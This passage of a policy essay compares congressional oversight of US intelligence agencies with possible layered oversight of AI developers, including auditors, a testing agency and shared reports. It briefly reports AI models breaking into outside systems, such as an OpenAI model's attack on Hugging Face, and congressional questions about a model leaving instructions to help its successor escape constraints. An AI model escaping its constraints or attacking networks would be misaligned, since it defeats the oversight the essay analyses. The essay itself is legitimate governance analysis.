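Congress can use its budget power well when a programme is public. In his letter to Cheney, Rockefeller mentioned Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large amounts of personal data for signs of terrorism. Congress cut off its funding in September 2003, after months of public criticism. The secret NSA programme continued, and some of the project's research reportedly moved to the NSA under other names. Ten years later, after the phone records programme became public, the House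 came within twelve votes of defunding it.

A committee that divides by party also loses much of its authority. Republicans withdrew from the Senate Intelligence Committee's study of CIA interrogation in 2009, after the Justice Department expanded its criminal investigation, which let opponents dismiss the result as partisan. The same committee's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election kept the support of most members of both parties and produced five volumes. Republicans and Democrats on the House committee issued competing reports on the same subject.

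Finally, a committee needs some way to publish. Under Senate rules, the intelligence committee can vote to disclose classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. The committee has been reluctant to use this power. In April 2014 it voted instead to ask the White House to declassify its interrogation summary, then spent eight months negotiating over what to black out. A single member can read secrets into the official record without being prosecuted, because the Constitution protects speech in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel did this in 1971 with the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But the Senate can punish a member who does so, and the intelligence committee would probably not trust that member again.

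### Abuses that may never have happened

Failures of oversight are easier to count than successes, because nobody holds a hearing when an agency drops an illegal plan that it would have had to tell Congress about. Zegart calls this anticipatory oversight and says it can be powerful, although from the outside it looks like no oversight. Some intelligence officials call it "the threat of the green felt table", after the table where witnesses sit.

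Robert Gates, a former CIA director, attended secret White House meetings under five presidents. In his 1996 memoir, *From the Shadows*, he wrote that "some awfully crazy schemes" might have gone ahead if officials hadn't expected hard questions from Congress. Such cases occasionally become public. In 1983, newspapers reported that the Reagan administration had dropped a CIA plan to overthrow the government of Suriname after the intelligence committees objected.

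Gates's testimony deserves some weight, since intelligence officials have often complained about oversight and he had no obvious reason to flatter Congress. But no one can count the schemes officials abandoned, or separate the committees' effect from that of lawyers, courts and newspapers. Deterrence also depends on officials expecting the committees to find out, and in 2001 and 2002 officials had reason to think a programme shown to four people would stay secret.

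The comparison with the years before 1975 favours the defenders of legislative oversight. The Church Committee found illegal spying on political opponents that had continued for decades under presidents of both parties, and no later inquiry has found such spying on that scale. Later programmes were also very large, but officials at least prepared legal opinions for them and told somebody in Congress.

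### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Oversight now relies heavily on the executive branch's willingness to answer questions, and that willingness has weakened. After American forces struck Iran in June 2025, and again after they captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to lawmakers. Her team accused lawmakers of leaking, according to The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’*, which cites two people familiar with the matter. Both pauses came when Congress had most reason to ask what the agencies knew.

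Officials who did appear sometimes said little. At a closed Senate hearing, officials from the FBI, the NSA and other agencies refused for two hours to say whether the administration wanted to renew Section 702 of FISA, even though senators from both parties pressed for an answer (Perez and Lyngaas, 2026, *Classified hearing erupted in frustration*). Section 702 lets the government collect foreigners' communications, and it also captures some Americans' messages. At the annual public hearing a few weeks into the 2026 war with Iran, Gabbard repeatedly declined to discuss what intelligence Trump had received about the war's likely consequences, according to AP's *Tulsi Gabbard says Iran's government still intact*.

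Congress let Section 702 expire on 14 June 2026. The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, by a drafter of the 2004 intelligence reform law, blames both Congress and the president, who had tied renewal to an unrelated voter identification bill. The lapse shows that Congress can still end a power by not renewing it, but it isn't evidence of careful oversight.

After Gabbard resigned in June, Trump named Bill Pulte acting director of national intelligence. Pulte was a housing regulator with no background in national security. An acting director doesn't need the Senate's approval, so senators lost the chance to question him before he took charge of the intelligence agencies.

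Legislatures may also give up some of that power permanently. In May the Senate committee approved a draft of the 2027 intelligence bill that would end Senate confirmation for four senior posts, including the chief lawyers of the CIA and the director's office. These lawyers decide whether secret programmes are legal, and the Justice Department's refusal in 2004 shows how much that can matter. Wyden voted against the bill. In a statement reproduced in Gorge News Center's *Wyden Votes ‘No’ on Flawed 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2026), he says it also leaves out whistleblower protections that earlier committee bills had included with bipartisan support.

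Inspectors general are less secure too. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen of them across the government, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

The committees are still asking for information. In its *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for 2026, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence demands a briefing on a special team in Gabbard's office, with a list of the team's staff and its funding sources. Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton, has resumed some briefings.

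## Could oversight of AI developers be divided among several bodies?

Several bodies could share oversight of AI developers, much as congressional committees, inspectors general and a secret court share oversight of American spy agencies. If one were careless or too friendly with a developer's leaders, another might still notice an abuse. But they would need separate sources of information, because overseers who rely on the same report can all miss what it leaves out.

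### What carries over from intelligence oversight

The easiest thing to copy is a bipartisan committee whose staff have security clearances. Congress already has secure rooms and rules for handling classified papers, but few people who could interpret a record of how a developer uses its models. Senator Maggie Hassan, the expected chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, has advertised for an adviser on AI security and safety, according to National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027*. Forethought also proposes bringing in technical experts through fellowships, building AI tools for lawmakers and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until it lost its funding in 1995.

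The president must keep the intelligence committees informed, and developers could likewise be required to tell a committee about significant internal uses of their unreleased models, if possible before those uses begin. Congress is a long way from having this information. Senator Mark Warner is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, yet his *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) describes how he and four other Democrats had to write to the administration to ask how it judges a model's risk to national security.

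A developer's equivalent of the president's covert-action finding might be a form that an executive signs before anyone uses a helpful-only version of a model for anything but testing. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a broader version. For every consequential decision, the company would record in advance who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse it. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary.

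They would also give every AI agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. In case A, someone would have to write down why 500 agents were reading company filings every day. If that person wrote "forecasting research", they would be lying under their own name.

The CIA's inspector general works inside the agency but also reports to Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that these evaluators would lack independent funding and the power to stop anything. They want embedded supervisors who are paid from a common fund supported by all the developers and who don't report to any chief executive. A supervisor could stop a very large training run, the release of a very capable model, or the use of agents outside a sealed test environment. That last power might cover a break-in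 in case C, but it would not cover a trading forecast that never left the company's computers.

### Why a developer is not like the CIA

Congress's main power over a spy agency is control of its budget, but AI developers get most of their money from customers and investors. Losing government work would hurt developers, but they could survive it. In March the Pentagon told its staff to remove Anthropic's products, and the company still sold shares to the public in November.

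Congress can still use its budget power over the agencies that test or buy models. For example, it could bar the NSA from spending money to use an unreleased model until the agency had told the committees. The law already sets this condition for new controlled access programmes. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly suggest that when legislatures fund military AI, they ask who can stop a system.

A developer also owns its models and records and has constitutional rights in them. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that Los Angeles could not make hotels show police their guest registers on demand without a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. In 1984 it held that trade secrets can be property, so a government that promises to keep them confidential and then publishes them may owe compensation. Neither ruling prevents oversight, and banks and drug makers are closely overseen. But a law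 on internal use would have to specify what officials can demand and let companies challenge them. These rights would also protect a developer from an administration that wanted to punish it.

Finally, technology executives, unlike the CIA, can and do donate to the campaigns of the people who oversee them. Truthout's *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members* reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who is about to become Speaker of the House, received $150,000 from executives at Anduril, which makes AI weapons.

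The staffer's program in Truthout's headline, built largely with Anthropic's Claude, produced a more direct example. An Anthropic researcher had resigned in September with a public warning about AI. Mesa's *Democrats' AI Dilemma* reports that the program suggested Jeffries avoid repeating the researcher's concerns because Anthropic had donated to Democrats. Jeffries' office said he did not know about the program and never used its material, so there is no evidence that the donations influenced him. Still, a human aide might have given the same advice. Congress could reduce the problem by barring members of an AI oversight committee from taking developers' money, or at least by requiring them to disclose it promptly.

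### A possible division of the work

The table describes one way to divide oversight. It combines powers that exist with others that Congress would have to create.

| Body | What it would see | What it could do | Who could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing agency | Unreleased models, including helpful-only versions, and the developer's full reports | Test models, demand records, suspend a dangerous use for a short time | Courts; Congress, through its budget and powers |
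| Cross-party committee of Congress | The same reports on the same day, and the agency's findings | Call witnesses, publish what it learns, propose laws | Courts; the rest of the chamber; voters |
| Courts | The evidence for a suspension or a demand for records | Uphold it, shorten it or end it | Higher courts; Congress, by changing the law |
| State governments | Reports under state law and complaints from employees | Investigate, fine and sue | Courts; Congress, by overriding state law |
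| Allied governments | Models their own institutes test and reports under their own laws | Restrict sales in their own markets, warn other governments | Their own courts and voters; Washington, by cutting off access |
| Auditors inside the developer | Usage logs, lists of who has access, staff | Report to the agency, the committee and a state at once | The agency, by withdrawing a licence for stated reasons; courts |

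Suppose in case C an auditor finds three people using a helpful-only version to probe outside networks. She sends her finding to the agency, the committee and California's attorney general on the same day. The agency suspends that use, and a judge hears the company's objections within a week or two. If the agency's head is a friend of the chief executive and does nothing, the committee and the attorney general know that he had the finding.

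In case B the agency would probably have no power to suspend the campaign, but the committee could tell the public who was behind the accounts. Since committee members might be the campaign's targets, the auditor should establish the facts before the committee publishes them.

Parts of this arrangement already exist or are planned. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes two laws on outside checks that California's governor has signed. One requires the state to designate independent organisations to assess frontier models by 1 January 2028, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. But the assessments are for models that developers release on the market, so they probably wouldn't cover an unreleased model.

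The committee and the agency would also need complete reports. In a commentary on OpenAI's federal plan, Khan points out that a developer could black out almost anything by calling it a trade secret. Khan proposes that the company file an unredacted copy with a regulator and that somebody settle disputes about what the public can read. Sending the same copy to the committee would stop the agency from quietly ignoring it.

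Congress could also share control over which models the rules cover. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the bill that would let the Department of Energy demand code and model weights, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system. The definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The secretary then couldn't exempt a favoured company without Congress's agreement. But Congress might take years to update a definition that had stopped working.

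State and allied governments matter as overseers because neither the White House nor the majority in Congress appoints their officials, but both could lose their visibility into AI developers. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on reports and audits, and Khan warns that if Congress does this before federal tests are ready, nobody will do the work for a while. Conner asks whether the White House's unpublished framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute might no longer see models before release.

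A government-run AI project would need to be divided too. Forethought wants somebody to draft a plan now, because officials in a crisis tend to use whatever plan already exists. The plan it proposes would have a governing board drawn from several groups, compulsory outside audits, oversight that works for classified projects, and powers that expire unless renewed. It would also guarantee access so that no single company controlled the whole system.

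Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a smaller body that would not require legislation. It would ask each developer to name who, inside and outside the company, can stop it, and would publish which answers were specific enough to check. The body would have five to seven members, none from a developer it judged, and no funder could supply more than 20% of its money. Only the other members could remove a member. The body would close after two years if no developer or investment fund had taken part.

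Rosenbacke and colleagues describe their proposal as a start, and their main evidence is a list of fifty older institutions, from juries to flight recorders, which they acknowledge are only analogies. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. Bank supervision in New York began with an agreement among the banks, whose clearing house inspected its members before the United States had a central bank. But a company can leave a voluntary scheme when a finding threatens years of work, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting oversight would need a law.

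### Three overseers and one report

Suppose that each of three overseers misses 30% of abuses. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss the same abuse is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

If three oversight bodies each miss 30% of abuses, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 2.7%. But if they each miss 30% because they all rely on a developer's report that leaves out 30% of abuses, they miss the same ones, and the combined figure is still 30%.

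Most real cases would lie in between. Let c be the share of abuses that the shared report omits, and m the chance that an overseer misses an abuse that the report does include. Then n overseers together miss

c + (1 − c) × mⁿ

In the table, a single overseer always misses 30%, and only the reason changes.

| Share of abuses the report omits | 1 overseer | 2 overseers | 3 overseers | 10 overseers |
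| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 9% | 2.7% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 30% | 14.4% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 30% | 21.3% | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Two fully independent overseers miss 9% of problems, while ten overseers who rely on the same report miss at least the 10% it omits. A government with a limited budget should therefore pay for a second independent source of information before it pays for a third overseer to read the same report.

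Information could come from several sources: the agency can test the model itself, auditors can read the logs, cloud companies have billing records, and employees can talk to a state attorney general. Members of both parties seem to see the need for such sources. In September ten representatives, including the main sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, wrote that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They cited the week that OpenAI went without noticing its own model's attack on Hugging Face.

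Separate sources don't make overseers completely independent, because some abuses are hard for anyone to spot. If each of three overseers misses 10% of the easier half of abuses and 50% of the harder half, each misses 30% on average, but all three miss 6.3%, compared with 2.7% if their misses were independent. Overseers might also be less independent because they use the same AI model to search the logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply an old legal rule, that one witness is no witness, to a model that checks another copy of itself.

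More overseers also mean more false alarms. If each of three independent overseers wrongly suspects 2% of innocent projects, as in the earlier example, together they would suspect about 59 in every 1,000. If two of the three had to agree, they would wrongly suspect only about one innocent project in 1,000, but they would miss 21.6% of abuses instead of 2.7%. It makes sense to let any one overseer ask questions but require a second to agree before an order lasts more than a few days.

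### What Congress has asked for

So far Congress has mostly written letters. On 3 August Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to provide, within 30 days, an unclassified explanation of how it limits access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. They also asked it to work with Congress on a public framework in law, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

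Some Republicans also want the government to know more about unreleased AI models. Senator Jim Banks wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, encouraging the administration to improve its visibility into these models (*Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). Banks was concerned about foreign adversaries and the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, not about executives misusing the models. Senator Mike Rounds, another Republican, joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in urging the White House to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

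Letters to the companies were not binding either. House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions in August, including whether one of its models had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints. They couldn't make the chief executives testify without the Republican Speaker's help (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas on 3 January 2027. Their committee leaders in the House have already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, mandatory incident reports and independent audits before release. Like many existing rules, these measures would probably miss an executive who exploits a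 model his company never releases. New laws would also have to survive Trump's veto and usually win 60 votes in the Senate, so investigations are likely to come first.

Hakeem Jeffries has created a task force under Representative Joe Neguse to coordinate several committees' investigations of alleged corruption in the Trump administration (International Business Times UK, *Hakeem Jeffries Launches 'Largest-Ever' Trump Corruption Task Force*). The task force might expose a private deal between officials and a developer. But because it is a Democratic body, Republicans will have an easy reason to dismiss its findings.

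A recent case suggests that the two parties can sometimes investigate together. In November, Nvidia, the chip company, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive with what it called input from senior officials. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects statements from Republican committee chairmen and Democrats who then demanded answers. House Republicans planned to question Huang even though Trump had pushed for his return.

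### Secrets, delays and party politics

Dividing oversight gives more people access to secrets. To use invented numbers, if each person with access had a 0.1% chance of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 2% with 20 people and 18% with 200. A leak might expose a chief executive's secret project, but it might also help a thief find the model's weights.

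Tiered access would limit this danger. Every committee member could see how many people use each version of a model and for what broad purposes. A few cleared staff could read the underlying records at the developer's office, and nobody outside the company would need a copy of the weights. For classified work, Rosenbacke and colleagues would let officials hide what a record contains but never that it exists. This rule is useful because a member who knows a record exists can at least ask why she can't read it.

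With several overseers, each may assume that another is dealing with a problem. A single overseer can also fail to act. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. For each finding, the law could name one official who must, within, say, ten days, either act or explain in writing why he has not. After that, the auditor or the committee could take the matter to court without him.

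Deadlines would also help reduce delay. Three bodies that each take 20 days need 60 days if they work one after another, but only 20 if they work at the same time. Sixty days is longer than Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview to themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow a short emergency stop that only a separate body could extend, and would give the company a quick appeal. They would also have developers publish how long each model took to build and how long outsiders took to check it, so people could see whether the overseers were falling behind.

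Party politics is the hardest problem to remove. A majority could use its subpoenas to punish a developer that had donated to the other side, or a member could leak that a rival's campaign had received early use of a model. Both parties should therefore receive the same documents on the same day, and a log should show who opened them. The minority should also have some power to demand records, or oversight of a developer will stop whenever its allies win the majority.

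A 1928 law offers a precedent. It lets any seven members of the House oversight committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart, request information from a federal agency, whichever party they belong to. The law doesn't cover companies, so members could use it to request a developer's reports only once an agency had them. The courts have never settled whether members can sue if the agency refuses.
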